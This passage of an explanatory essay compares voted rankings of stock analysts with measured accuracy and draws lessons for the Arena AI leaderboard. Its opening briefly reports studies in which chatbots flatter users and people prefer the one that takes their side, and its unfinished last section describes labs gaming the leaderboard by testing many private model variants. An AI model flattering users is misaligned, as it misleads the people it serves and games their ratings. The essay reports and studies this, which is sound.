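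But a rival answer can expose an error only if it doesn't repeat that error. If the two answers conflict, the voter knows that at least one is wrong but not which, and may choose the one that sounds more certain. The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study were shown two answers at once and still missed more errors in the assertive ones.

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who consulted more AI sources were more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was right, but consulting more sources had no detectable benefit when it was wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that tend to mislead AI systems, so the other sources may have made the same mistake. Participants also decided whether to consult other sources, and those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

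Seeing a second answer may protect people even less against flattery, because they can recognise flattery and still enjoy it. More than half of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred the chatbot that took their side, even after trying a neutral one and a challenging one. A direct test would show some people flawed answers alone and others the same answers beside better ones. None of these experiments did that, so the ratings of single answers cannot be used to predict how many votes would be gained or lost on Arena.

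## Whether analysts voted the best are more accurate

Since the early 1990s, researchers have used company earnings and share prices to test whether the analysts who win investors' votes are also accurate. They disagree, partly because they measure accuracy differently.

### How investors choose the All-America team

The All-America Research Team ranks analysts of US companies, one industry at a time. The poll now runs under the name Extel, previously Institutional Investor, according to the investment bank Evercore (2025). For the October 2025 ranking, 4,430 people at 1,705 asset management firms voted. BofA Global Research (2026), part of Bank of America, describes the procedure. Voters rank the best brokerages in each sector and separately rate individual analysts. Extel weights each vote by the commissions that the voter's firm generates for US brokers. The top three analysts in a sector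 win places, and anyone else with at least 65% of the third-place score is a runner-up.

The weights make this vote very different from Arena's, where each visitor's vote counts about equally. Suppose, hypothetically, that one firm pays $40 million in commissions and ten others pay $2 million each. The large firm gives analyst A three stars and analyst B five, while each small firm gives A five and B three. If the weights were proportional to commissions, A would score 40 × 3 + 20 × 5 = 220 and B would score 40 × 5 + 20 × 3 = 260, so B would win even though ten of the eleven firms preferred A.

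Extel used to weight votes by the assets a firm managed, and 2025 was the seventh year since it switched to weighting them by commissions. In *A Resilient Year in America Equities Research*, Extel's own account of the survey, DeLuca (2025) argues that commissions better reflect how investors value and reward research. Voters remain anonymous, but Extel says the people they vote for can see the regions and sizes of the voting firms.

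Most research concerns earlier polls. *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?* (Fang and Yasuda, 2013) describes a questionnaire that asked about stock picking, earnings forecasts, written reports and overall service, so accuracy was only part of what voters judged. Between 1993 and 2009, about 8% of analysts were on the ranked list at any time, and the list changed slowly. From one year to the next, 70% of the analysts in first or second place stayed in the top two, and only 6% dropped off the list. About 2% of unranked analysts joined it. Either lasting skill or lasting fame could explain this stability.

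### Rankings computed from results

From 1993, *The Wall Street Journal* published a ranking based on the returns from analysts' recommendations instead of votes. *Star sell-side analysts listed by Institutional Investor, The Wall Street Journal* (Kucheev, Ruiz and Sorensson, 2015) explains that an analyst's score was a sum of one-day returns. The newspaper assumed that an investor bought the day before each recommendation and sold at the end of the day it came out, which few investors could have done. The rule also favoured analysts who published on days when the price was moving anyway. For example, if a company's shares jumped 8% after it announced strong profits and an analyst upgraded them that afternoon, the analyst got credit for a gain that came before the advice.

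To be eligible, an analyst had to cover at least five qualifying stocks in an industry, normally including two of its ten largest. In 2001, 1,370 of more than 4,000 analysts met the requirements, according to a research summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The rule put smaller brokerages at a disadvantage because they tend to follow smaller companies, so even this ranking based on measured performance depended partly on prominence.

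StarMine has given two kinds of award since 1998, each to three analysts per industry. For its stock-picking award, it builds a portfolio from all of an analyst's recommendations and compares the return with the industry's. For its earnings award, it compares the accuracy and timing of an analyst's forecasts with those of other analysts. Timing matters because earnings are easier to forecast the day before they are reported than months earlier.

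Few analysts appear in both the voted and the measured rankings. Kucheev and colleagues found that, in an average year, only 9% of Institutional Investor's stars were also among StarMine's top stock pickers. Each list contained roughly 4% of all analysts, so the overlap would have been about 4% by chance. The *Journal*'s ranking and StarMine's stock-picking award, which both reward profitable recommendations, shared 31% of their analysts.

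### Forecast error and abnormal return

One of the two main ways researchers score analysts is by forecast error, the difference between the earnings an analyst predicted and the earnings the company reported, usually per share. A forecast of $2.10 per share is ten cents off if the company earns $2.00.

Abnormal return is the profit from following an analyst's recommendations, beyond what an investor would expect from taking the same risks without advice. In its simplest form,

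abnormal return = portfolio return − [safe return + β × (market return − safe return)]

The safe return is what an investor could earn without taking risk, and β measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. Suppose the market gains 2% in a month, the safe return is 0.2%, and a portfolio with a β of 1.2 gains 3%. Its expected return is 0.2 + 1.2 × 1.8 = 2.36%, so its abnormal return is 0.64%. Most of the studies below also adjust for company size, share price relative to the company's accounting value, and recent rises in share price. Otherwise, an analyst could look skilled just by recommending a type of share that happened to do well.

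Some studies combine all of an analyst's recommendations in a long-short portfolio, which buys the stocks the analyst rates a buy and bets against those rated a sell. Its return is the return on the buys minus the return on the sells, so a sell recommendation adds to it when the stock falls.

### What the studies compared

Emery and Li (2009), in *Are the Wall Street Analyst Rankings Popularity Contests?*, concluded that both the *Journal*'s ranking and Institutional Investor's are popularity contests, with some qualifications. Leone and Wu (2007) had concluded that voted stars have lasting skill, and Fang and Yasuda largely agree. Louis Chan and colleagues looked only at earnings forecasts, in work that the University of Illinois News Bureau described in *Star status among financial analysts overrated, new study says*. Gresse and Porteu de la Morandiere (2016) studied the European polls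 in *Rising and Senior Stars in European Financial Analyst Rankings*.

| Study | Period and sample | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1984–2002, over 13,000 analysts | Best and worst forecasters | Average gap of under one cent a share |
| Leone and Wu | 1991–2000 | Voted stars and other analysts | Stars' recommendations did better in the short term, before and after election |
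| Emery and Li | 1993–2005, 5,941 analysts | Stars and other analysts, in the year after the ranking | No significant difference for voted stars; the *Journal*'s stars made worse recommendations |
| Fang and Yasuda | 1994–2009, from a set of 392,711 recommendations | Voted stars and other analysts | Stars earned up to 0.6 points a month more with early access; without it, only top-ranked stars' buys did better, by 0.3 points |
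| Kucheev and colleagues | 2003–2013, 177,308 recommendations | Four groups of stars and other analysts of the same companies | 1.42% a month for voted stars, 0.89% for non-stars |
| Gresse and Porteu de la Morandiere | 15 years of European rankings | What predicts a first election, re-election and a top place | Good recommendations helped analysts enter the ranking but not stay in it |

### Small gaps in forecasting

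The one-cent gap in accuracy that Chan and colleagues found is small, equal to half of one per cent of earnings for a company that earns $2 a share. Analysts forecast better when they had more experience, followed fewer companies, updated their forecasts as news came in and worked for larger brokerages, but none of these factors made a large difference. Like the AI models in Fradkin and colleagues' study, the analysts are so close in accuracy that other qualities can easily decide the ranking, even if voters care about accuracy.

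Analysts voted the best probably do forecast slightly more accurately than others. Fang and Yasuda cite several earlier studies that found this, and in their own data, analysts with larger past errors were less likely to be voted stars. Emery and Li found no significant difference in accuracy in the year after the ranking, but their study could easily have missed an advantage of a fraction of a cent.

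Emery and Li found that the factors that most influenced the vote related to recognition, meaning how well known an analyst already was. According to HKUST's summary, the accuracy of recommendations had the smallest effect on Institutional Investor's ranking, at 3.83%. In Fang and Yasuda's analysis, frequent updates, broad coverage, long experience and a prestigious employer all raised an analyst's chances of winning a place. Together with measures of forecasting, these accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in who won.

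### Who can profit from a star's advice

Analysts can differ more in their stock recommendations than in their earnings forecasts, but the size of the stars' advantage depends on when an investor hears the advice. Large clients, who carry the most weight in the vote, often hear it before publication. To estimate these clients' returns, Fang and Yasuda assumed that they bought at the close of the day before each recommendation and held the shares for 30 days. Stars' buy recommendations then earned an abnormal return of 2.81% a month, compared with 2.23% for those of other analysts. Clients who heard early could therefore have earned most of that return by following analysts without a title.

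Investors who waited for publication did much worse. For them, only analysts ranked first or second had an advantage, and only on buy recommendations. Kucheev and colleagues quote lower figures from Fang and Yasuda's work, apparently for these later purchases, of 1.25% a month for all stars' buy recommendations and 1.09% for other analysts'.

The ranking was thus more useful to the large investors who voted than to people who read it in the magazine. This is reasonable for a poll of clients, since the service they were judging included early advice. But it means a vote can accurately reflect what an analyst is worth to the voter and still be a poor guide for everyone else.

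#### Skill, luck or influence

Higher returns don't prove that stars analyse companies better. Investors might elect someone after a lucky year and then push up the prices of the stocks the new star recommends. The title might also give an analyst better access to company managers, who could pass on useful information.

Fang and Yasuda tested both explanations. If stars merely moved prices, the gains should have faded once the excitement passed, but they did not reverse. In 2000, a US rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, stopped companies from giving selected analysts important news in private. If the stars' lead depended on private information from managers, it should have shrunk after that, but it did not disappear. Their lead was also about the same size before the election as after, which would be a surprising coincidence if luck explained the earlier lead and influence explained the later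 one.

These tests are good evidence that skill explains part of the gap, which is all Fang and Yasuda claim. They don't show that voters recognise the skill, since voters could just be choosing analysts at prestigious firms, who have more help. Fang and Yasuda therefore compared analysts whose record, experience and employer gave them similarly high chances of election. Those whom investors elected, especially to the top places, later made better buy recommendations than the others, so voters evidently knew something that those three factors didn't capture.

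Voters could also change their minds about analysts. In 2002 and 2003, new rules and a $1.4 billion settlement over biased research led brokerages to cut budgets and pay, and many successful stars left the profession. Voters promoted new analysts and demoted some of the remaining stars. The demoted analysts had already been doing worse than the others and continued to do so, while the newcomers did well before and after their promotion.

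In Europe, by contrast, Gresse and Porteu de la Morandiere found that popularity mattered more than skill, and that the size of an analyst's employer mattered most. An analyst needed to make good recommendations to enter the ranking, but the quality of those recommendations did not affect whether the analyst was re-elected or reached the top. This result and the American one may both be right, because the American voters were responding to an upheaval that had emptied many places on the list, which gave them an unusually strong reason to reconsider the rest.

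### Why the studies disagree

Emery and Li found no lasting advantage for voted stars in a period that overlaps heavily with Fang and Yasuda's. One reason is that they scored analysts by how reliably their recommendations beat the industry, not by how much. Their measure is a t-statistic, which divides the average return by its standard error:

t = average return / (standard deviation / √n)

where n is the number of observations. Take two invented analysts with 12 months of results. One beats the industry by 1% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 2%, and scores 1.73. The other beats it by 2%, with a standard deviation of 6%, and scores 1.15. The second analyst made more money for clients but ranks lower.

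Fang and Yasuda object to this penalty for volatile returns. They are right if the aim is to measure how profitable the advice was. But steady gains are harder to attribute to luck, so Emery and Li's measure makes sense as a test of skill.

Leone and Wu's result is more favourable, but according to Fang and Yasuda it is based on short-term price reactions and on data that end before Regulation Fair Disclosure took full effect. A price can jump because the advice is good or because a famous analyst gave it, and a short-term measure does not separate the two.

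#### The same rankings with a different method

Kucheev and colleagues' results show how much can depend on method. In the 2015 paper, they held each stock for 30 days and treated "hold" recommendations as sells. They later redid the analysis with slightly more data, holding stocks for up to a year, counting only actual sell recommendations as sells and adding companies that no star analyst covered. The table gives the monthly abnormal returns of long-short portfolios in the year after each ranking.

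| Analysts | 30-day holding period | Holding period of up to a year |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* stars | 1.58% | 0.63% |
| StarMine earnings estimators | 1.52% | 0.97% |
| Institutional Investor stars | 1.42% | 0.14% |
| StarMine stock pickers | 0.99% | 0.54% |
| Non-stars | 0.89% | 0.47% |

Voted stars beat non-stars by about half a percentage point a month under the first method, but trailed non-stars by about a third of a point under the second, a statistically significant gap. StarMine's earnings estimators were the only group of stars that did significantly better than non-stars under the second method.

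The voted stars' weak result came from their sell recommendations. Their buys earned 0.32% a month, compared with 0.18% for non-stars' buys. But the stocks they rated as sells rose by 0.18% after the adjustment for risk, while non-stars' sells fell by 0.29%. This problem was hard to detect with the first method, because holds made up about 90% of its combined portfolio of holds and sells. Fang and Yasuda also counted holds as sells, so their results for sells provide little evidence about how well stars spot a stock that is about to fall.

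The longer holding period probably matters too. When Kucheev and colleagues extended the period from 30 to as many as 180 days in the 2015 paper, the abnormal returns shrank and the earnings estimators overtook the *Journal*'s stars. Someone who trades on every recommendation could reasonably prefer a different ranking from someone who buys shares for a year.

Neither column shows the profit an investor would have made. A return of 1.58% a month compounds to about 21% a year, but the calculation ignores trading costs, which would be high for someone who replaced the whole portfolio every 30 days. The order of the groups is also uncertain. In the 2015 paper, the buy recommendations of the four groups of stars did not differ significantly in the year after the rankings. In the later analysis, even with more than ten years of data, the voted stars' 0.14% has a standard error of about 0.15 percentage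 points, so the plausible range is roughly −0.15% to 0.43%.

### Luck in the measured rankings

Ranking analysts by results avoids a popularity contest but gives luck a large role. A year's stock returns reflect an analyst's skill and also events that nobody could have foreseen. The winners tend to be people who had both skill and good luck, and only the skill carries over to the next year. Statisticians call the resulting fall regression to the mean. If skill and luck are independent and both follow a bell curve,

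expected lead next year = r × this year's lead

r = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of luck)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so if luck has twice the standard deviation of skill, it has four times the variance, and r is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. An analyst who beat the average by 3 percentage points this year should expect to beat it by only 0.6 points next year. Even if no analyst had any skill, the top 5% would finish about two standard deviations above average one year, then come out average the next.

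The *Journal*'s stars earned 3.29% a month in the year that won them their places, compared with 0.90% for non-stars, according to Kucheev and colleagues' 2015 paper. The next year, the stars earned 1.58% a month and non-stars 0.86%. (The paper's introduction gives the last figure as 0.89%, which is the one in the table above.) The stars' lead fell from 2.39 percentage points to 0.72, about 30% of its earlier size. StarMine's number-one stock pickers fell further, from 2.95% in the award year to 0.87% in the next, level with non-stars.

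Even less of the lead remained in the later analysis, which used the longer holding period. The lead of the *Journal*'s stars over non-stars fell from 1.71 points to 0.16, and that of StarMine's stock pickers fell from 1.51 to 0.08. Neither remaining lead is distinguishable from zero.

Emery and Li found that the *Journal*'s stars did worse than non-stars afterwards. Regression to the mean cannot fully explain this, because losing their luck should only bring the stars back towards average. The one-day scoring rule may have contributed, if it rewarded analysts for joining price jumps that later reversed, but the result could also be particular to those years.

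In the 2015 paper, the monthly return of StarMine's earnings estimators rose from 1.38% in the award year to 1.52% in the next. The lack of a decline is not very surprising, because StarMine had not chosen them for their stock returns, so there was no reason to expect unusual luck in the award-year figure. Their lead of half a point over non-stars in the later analysis is more persuasive. Kucheev and colleagues also cite Kerl and Ohlert (2015), who found that StarMine's award winners continued to forecast earnings more accurately than others but were no better at predicting share prices. Analysts have much more control over the quality of their earnings forecasts than over how the market reacts to the news.

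Voting may be less likely to reward a single lucky year than a formula based only on that year's results. In Fang and Yasuda's data, the stars' lead did not shrink sharply after each election, as would be expected if investors had simply elected analysts who had just been lucky. In *Stars are treated differently*, Klement describes newer research by Gil Aharoni and colleagues, who found that Institutional Investor's voters reward high-quality forecasts that earn investors abnormal returns. Klement adds that voters who looked only at performance might promote people who had merely been lucky.

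Recent evidence on rankings based on measured performance is limited. Among companies in the Nasdaq 100 index from 2010 to 2020, StarMine's award winners beat other analysts by about 0.55 points a month on sell recommendations, with no detectable difference on buy recommendations. But the winners made only about 2% of the recommendations, or 11 to 16 a year, so a few good or bad calls could have changed the result.

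## Why analyst votes depart from accuracy

Investors vote for the analyst who has been most useful to them, and that depends on much more than forecast accuracy. Their votes also depend on whom they know and on what analysts do to win them.

### What voters want from an analyst

Of the roughly dozen criteria that Institutional Investor's poll has covered, voters rated industry knowledge and integrity the most important and put stock picking and accurate earnings estimates at the bottom. Jung, Lu and Wu (2019), in *How does reputational capital affect professional behavior?*, cite a 2011 review by Bradshaw that reports similar priorities, with industry knowledge, professionalism, accessibility, access to company managers and special services ranking somewhat above written reports, recommendations and forecasts.

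For its first ranking, in 1972, Institutional Investor asked money managers which analysts served them best. The magazine never intended the poll to rank stock pickers, according to *The Plot to Overthrow the All-America Research Team*, a history it published by a former contributor. Its founder, Gilbert Kaplan, admitted at the time that managers would favour analysts who had helped them make money, and that the results would depend on who was asked and which industries were doing well. Robert Teitelman, a former editor, says voters "don't care if someone misses a call; everyone does."

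Fund managers have good reasons for these priorities. They make their own investment decisions and can compare many analysts' forecasts for the same company. If the best and worst forecasters differ by less than a cent a share on average, as Chan and colleagues found, a slightly better estimate helps a manager little. An explanation of how an industry works may be much more useful, because it can inform many decisions.

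In 2000 the financial website TheStreet.com scored analysts on both investors' votes and the analysts' stock picks. Laurie Meisler, who had run Institutional Investor's rankings since 1980, had moved to the site in 1999 to build a rival ranking. She polled the investors who traded US shares most actively. Few of the analysts who won the most votes ranked near the top for stock picking. In their comments, voters praised original insights and unusual perspectives, and Meisler concluded that managers most wanted analysts who "make them think".

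Luck could explain much of that mismatch. In the earlier example, luck had twice the standard deviation of skill in a year's stock picking, so the correlation between skill and results was √0.2, or about 0.45. Even if voters knew every analyst's true skill and elected the top 5%, only about a fifth of their picks would finish in the top 5% for results that year. The voters' comments are better evidence of what they wanted, although the story comes from the magazine that Meisler's ranking was meant to replace.

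Some voters comment on an analyst's service rather than insight. In Institutional Investor's *2015 All-America Research Team Voters Share Their Views* (2015), one voter says clients call an analyst "Gumby", after the bendable toy, because he bends over backward for them.

But voters still consider accuracy. Hashim found that analysts who set poor target prices, the prices they expect shares to reach, were significantly less likely to be voted stars. Voters may expect reasonable accuracy and use other criteria to choose among the analysts who meet that standard, as MedArena's clinicians may have done with answers.

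### Prominence and looks

No investor can know every analyst in every industry, so prominent analysts have an advantage in votes. *Gender and Beauty in the Financial Analyst Profession* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) found that working for a larger brokerage raised an analyst's chances in the United States and China, as Gresse and Porteu de la Morandiere had found in Europe. Following larger companies also helped, as did covering more companies in fewer industries. *Beauty Premium?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper on the United States alone, found that analysts did better if they worked in New York or appeared more often in the news.

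Analysts may have earned some of these advantages. A large brokerage can offer more assistants, more data and a bigger sales team, and journalists may quote an analyst because the analyst knows the industry well. Li and colleagues controlled for forecast accuracy in their comparisons, but accuracy is a poor measure of the industry knowledge that voters say they value most.

Critics often call the American poll a beauty contest, and both papers tested whether analysts' looks affect the results. The researchers collected US analysts' photographs from LinkedIn and had about ten online workers rate each photograph from 1 to 100. In the 2017 paper, which covered 1,135 analysts from 2013 to 2015, looks had no significant effect on the average analyst's chance of winning a place.

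Looks did help men in industries where performance was hard to judge because there were fewer forecasts and more disagreement among analysts. A man whose looks were rated one standard deviation higher was about 4% more likely to win in these industries, a gain of only about a third of a percentage point on the average chance of 8%. Voters seem to rely more on appearance when they have less evidence of performance, much as Arena's voters may rely on formatting when they cannot check an answer.

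The 2019 version added China's New Fortune poll and found that voters there behaved differently. The table compares analysts after adjusting for factors including age, experience, employer and the companies they covered. The figures for winning a place also adjust for forecast accuracy.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts studied | 1,121 | 442 |
| Average chance of a place | 9% | 37% |
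| Women's forecasts compared with men's | No significant difference | More accurate |
| Women's chance of a place compared with men's | 1.0 point higher | 3.3 points lower |
| Effect of better looks (one standard deviation) | None on average, but a penalty for women | 3.2 points higher |

The average chance is much higher in China because the Chinese sample includes only analysts who entered the contest. *Gender and beauty in the financial analyst profession* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reported the same main conclusions when it appeared in the *Review of Accounting Studies*.

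Votes departed from accuracy more clearly in China than in the United States. Women in China made better forecasts than men but were less likely to win, and good looks helped even though they had no significant link with accuracy. In the United States, women were slightly more likely to win than men with similar records. *The Disturbing Bias Behind the All-America Research Team Vote* (Whyte, 2019), Institutional Investor's own article about the study, reports that this advantage disappeared for women in the top tenth for looks. The American results for women are less certain because the sample included only about 100 women, few of whom won places.

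Li and colleagues suggest that American voters had less need to judge by appearance because they could look at longer records. The American analysts averaged 8.5 years of experience, compared with 2.2 for the Chinese analysts. The ballots may also have contributed, since New Fortune used the analysts' photographs in its vote, whereas American voters may never have seen the LinkedIn pictures. However, if American voters had simply not known what many analysts looked like, looks might have mattered more for analysts who worked in New York or got more media coverage. They did not matter significantly more for either group.

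### Private advice

Investors also vote on advice that the public never sees. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2022) uses Chinese fund managers' secret ballots from 2010 to 2016 in the Crystal Ball Awards, a poll similar to New Fortune's that the magazine *Capital Week* runs. Managers vote in late October, before companies report their earnings for the year, so they cannot yet know whose annual forecasts were closest.

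Chinese analysts rarely publish a negative opinion. Of the 123,097 recommendations in the study, about 95% were "buy" or "strong buy", and about 0.1% were "sell" or "strong sell". A promising company and a mediocre one can therefore have the same public rating, and a manager who privately learns which is which can profit from it.

Hirshleifer and colleagues use a simple example to show why an analyst might keep the public ratings vague. Suppose that an analyst recommends two kinds of stock equally often. Measured from today's price of 0, the good kind is really worth 2 and the bad kind −1. Investors who see only the recommendation should be willing to pay the average:

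0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5

A manager who knows whether a stock is good or bad can buy a good one at 0.5 and gain 1.5, or sell a bad one at 0.5 and avoid losing 1.5. If the analyst published which stocks were good and which were bad, their prices would immediately move to 2 and −1, and the private tip would be worthless.

#### Traces of a whisper

Nobody recorded the private conversations, so Hirshleifer and colleagues looked for signs of them in the funds' trades. They called the pattern "say buy, whisper sell" and measured it for each manager and analyst as

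whisper-sell share = sales of stocks that the analyst publicly recommended / all the fund's sales in that industry

On average, 30% of the value of the shares a fund sold in the analyst's industry over half a year was in companies that the analyst recommended. For example, a fund that sold 10 million yuan of bank shares would have sold 3 million yuan in recommended banks. The average for purchases was also 30%, so managers did not generally follow the public advice.

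Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of whisper-sell behaviour raised the chance that a manager gave the analyst a first-choice vote by half a percentage point, a relative increase of about 10% on the average chance of 5.03%. A sale alone could mean that the manager simply disagreed with the analyst, but disagreement should have made a vote for that analyst less likely.

Other results point to private advice. The link was stronger when the fund had little money in the analyst's industry, and so probably less expertise, and when it traded heavily through the analyst's brokerage. It was also stronger when the stocks the manager had sold later did badly. Managers would have been grateful for this if the analyst had privately told them to sell, but would have held it against the analyst if they had relied on the public recommendation.

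#### Who gained and who lost

The next table shows the recommended stocks' returns, relative to those of similar stocks, from the 2nd to the 40th trading day after each recommendation. It groups the stocks by what the managers who voted for the analyst did with them on average.

| What the analyst's voters did | Share of recommendations | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | 33.6% | +1.04% |
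| Did not trade | 34.1% | −1.04% |
| Sold | 32.3% | −1.37% |
| All recommendations | 100% | −0.45% |

Someone who bought only what the voting managers bought would have earned 1.49 percentage points more than someone who bought every recommended stock. Stocks that the voters were selling still rose by 1.24% around the day of the recommendation, which means other investors were taking the advice at face value. Those stocks then fell back over the next two months. The losers were probably mostly small investors.

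Those investors may not have realised that they were doing badly, because the recommendations beat the market as a whole by an average of 1.36% when they weren't compared with similar stocks. When a fund manager's average vote for a brokerage's analysts rose by one place, the brokerage's share of the fund's trades rose by about 3% to 5% the following year.

This evidence is indirect. Funds disclosed their full holdings only twice a year, so it is often unclear whether a manager sold before or after the recommendation. Some managers may also have sold because the price was already falling, although the gap between the stocks they bought and sold remained when Hirshleifer and colleagues compared stocks with similar recent returns. The effect on votes is also small. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024) kept their conclusion in the version published in the *Review of Finance*, where they call the votes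 "apparently" payback for private information.

If they are right, the record of an analyst's public recommendations is a poor test of whether investors voted well. The analyst who gives a manager the most accurate private advice may have a mediocre public record, partly from keeping the best information for clients. The vote would then reflect a service that most investors do not receive, like the early access in Fang and Yasuda's study. Arena's battles are anonymous, so votes there cannot be exchanged for favours in this way.

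### Canvassing for votes

A place in the rankings is worth a lot of money. Li and colleagues cite research by Groysberg, Healy and Maber (2011) in which American star analysts earned 61% more than other analysts. Analysts therefore campaign for votes, and have almost since the poll began. In 1976 a columnist for *New York* magazine complained that they saved road trips and major reports for the month or two before the questionnaires went out in June.

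An analyst who was ranked every year from 1986 to 1999 told Institutional Investor that she had made as many as 150 calls a month. She knew analysts who routinely made more, some of whom could finish a call in a minute or two. Brokerages hired specialists to run their campaigns, and a former employee of the bank Bear Stearns claims on LinkedIn to have moved a firm from 12th place to 2nd. *Beauty Premium?* quotes a fund company executive who told *The Wall Street Journal* in 1998 that requests for visits surged between February and May, which he called "the Institutional Investor tour."

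Some of the canvassing is public. On a web page for clients, *It's not just research. It's results*, BofA Global Research introduces four of its analysts, links to their reports and asks for support in the survey.

Canvassing does not always make votes less informative, because a call may contain useful research and voters say they value being able to reach an analyst. But calls made mainly to be remembered take time away from research, and a burst of attention just before the vote favours whoever called most recently. The magazine concedes that the complaint about gaming is partly true.

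#### The poll that stopped

In China, the rewards and the campaigning were both more extreme. An ordinary analyst with five years' experience earned about $75,000 a year, while one on the New Fortune list could make $1 million or more, according to Bloomberg's *Scandal-Plagued Analyst Contest Halted as China Cracks Down* (2018). The New Fortune contest had already had several scandals over bribes and other misconduct. In September 2018, a video spread online of a brokerage's staff at a rowdy dinner with a client, and the brokerage suspended two analysts. Within days, 30 securities firms had withdrawn under pressure from the authorities, and New Fortune suspended that year's poll, in which more than 1,500 analysts had been due to compete.

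*Star Analysts' Voting in Emerging Market* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that earnings forecasts became less optimistic and more accurate when the New Fortune poll was suspended and analysts had no vote to win. The effect reversed when the poll returned.

Guo and colleagues attribute the change to reduced pressure from fund managers. A fund benefits from upbeat forecasts for companies whose shares it owns, so an analyst who needs the manager's vote has a reason to issue them. The effect was strongest for analysts who worked at small brokerages or had less experience as stars, perhaps because they were less sure of their votes. During the suspension, analysts also visited companies less often with managers of small funds but continued to visit on their own, which suggests that they had arranged some joint visits to please voters.

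The reversal makes this evidence much stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a general trend towards caution would be unlikely to reverse just as the poll came back. But the evidence comes from one suspension in one country. Regulators were also fining firms heavily for market manipulation at the time, which could have made analysts more careful.

Competing for votes may also improve some forecasts. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Cheng and colleagues that used the same Crystal Ball ballots. It found that analysts made more accurate earnings forecasts but more optimistic recommendations for companies that the voters' funds owned. Analysts may have worked harder on the companies that mattered to voters while also avoiding public advice that could hurt the share price. The two results on forecast accuracy are hard to reconcile, though one compares companies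 and the other compares periods with and without a New Fortune vote.

#### Research instead of dinners

Bloomberg's *China’s Analyst Contest Was Halted by Scandal. Now It’s Preparing to Restart* (2019) reported that New Fortune and seven other publishers of rankings had signed an agreement with the country's securities association before the contest resumed. The publishers promised to ban vote-soliciting that had nothing to do with research and to permanently expel any analyst caught paying bribes for support.

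Wang, Chang and Wan (2023), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, studied the effects of a 2019 standard that banned analysts from soliciting votes. The affected brokerages spent less on business entertainment. Their analysts visited companies more often and produced more high-quality reports on industries, but not on individual companies. Most of these changes occurred during voting.

The timing suggests that analysts were still competing for votes, but now with research. Industry reports were a sensible choice because voters in the American poll say they value industry knowledge most, and Chinese voters may well feel the same. Investors presumably benefit more from a good industry report than from a dinner. But analysts can write better industry reports without making more accurate forecasts, and a ban on soliciting does not change what voters reward.

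### What winning changes

A ranking can also become less reliable after the vote if winning changes how analysts behave. To test this, Jung and colleagues compared analysts who had just won with analysts who had just lost, rather than all stars with all other analysts, because those two groups already differed before the vote.

One study used Institutional Investor's scores from 2001 to 2014 to compare third-placed analysts, the last to count as stars, with the first runners-up in fourth place. Third-placed analysts scored 11.79 on average and first runners-up 9.89, but many pairs were much closer, and some tests included only pairs within one point of each other. When the gap is that small, who gets the star title is largely a matter of chance. The two groups' forecasts had not differed significantly in the year before the ranking, so a difference that appears afterwards probably comes from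 the title itself. Statisticians call this method a regression discontinuity design.

After the vote, narrow winners made more optimistic earnings forecasts than narrow losers, by about 17 cents a share in one of the main comparisons. Their forecasts were also further from those of other analysts and, in the equivalent comparison, missed actual earnings by 11 cents more. Yet share prices reacted more strongly when winners revised their forecasts. Winners also added more companies to their coverage and were more likely to change employers.

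Jung and colleagues think that the star title emboldens analysts. A bold, optimistic forecast attracts attention and encourages clients to buy shares, which earns commissions for the brokerage. An analyst with an established reputation also risks less by being wrong. Optimism increased more among analysts who had also been stars in the previous three years, which fits this explanation.

The size of the loss in accuracy is uncertain because a few very large misses can shift the average considerably. Half of the third-placed analysts' forecasts were within 12 cents of actual earnings, but the worst was off by about $14. The comparison also cannot show whether the winners became less accurate or the narrow losers became more accurate, perhaps by working harder to win a place the next year.

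These findings are compatible with Fang and Yasuda's more favourable results for stars after the election. Jung and colleagues studied earnings forecasts rather than returns, and only compared analysts who narrowly won with those who narrowly missed. An analyst can become somewhat less accurate after winning and still be better than average.

Most winners kept their titles despite the larger errors. In the following year, 56.4% of third-placed analysts stayed in the top three, while 36.6% of first runners-up entered it. Jung and colleagues present these figures only as description, since analysts may have kept their places for many reasons, including the title.

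Voters may also judge stars more leniently. In newer research by Aharoni and colleagues, as Klement summarises it, voters punish analysts who are not yet stars for bad forecasts but tend to overlook the mistakes of established stars. Klement sees a practical reason for this: if stars could lose their place over a single mistake, they would share only their safest ideas, and investors want to hear the riskier ones too. The disadvantage is that analysts who have made the list gain more from bold forecasts than from careful ones.

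Analysts still do some of their work carefully after winning a vote. Aharoni, Shemesh and Zapatero (2019), in *Does Competition between Stars Increase Output?*, found that star analysts made substantially more accurate earnings forecasts when they were competing with other stars. Stars apparently concentrate their efforts on the companies where investors can compare them with another star.

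## How labs and voters can game a model leaderboard

Financial analysts phone investors to ask for their votes. AI labs can't phone Arena's anonymous visitors, but they can raise their scores in other ways. A lab can test many private, unreleased variants of a model and publish only the one that scored best, or it can tune a model to voters' tastes. Anyone can also cast dishonest votes to raise or lower a model's rank. Each tactic needs its own remedy, because new votes will correct a lucky score but won't remove the advantage of a model tuned to please voters.

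### The best of 27

Arena has let labs test unreleased models since March 2024. A model appears in battles under a codename until its score stabilizes, then leaves the site, and Arena tells only the lab how it did. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, a 2025 post for the site's second anniversary, reports more than 300 of these tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

The practice became controversial in April 2025, when Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Arena leaves private variants out of the data it releases, so the researchers also collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025. They found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic labs. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's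 separate leaderboard for questions about images.

The researchers had to infer who made each variant from its answers, so they may have misattributed some. They also studied the three months just before a Meta launch, which would make Meta look unusually active. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena, and that they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few battles.

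#### How much luck is worth

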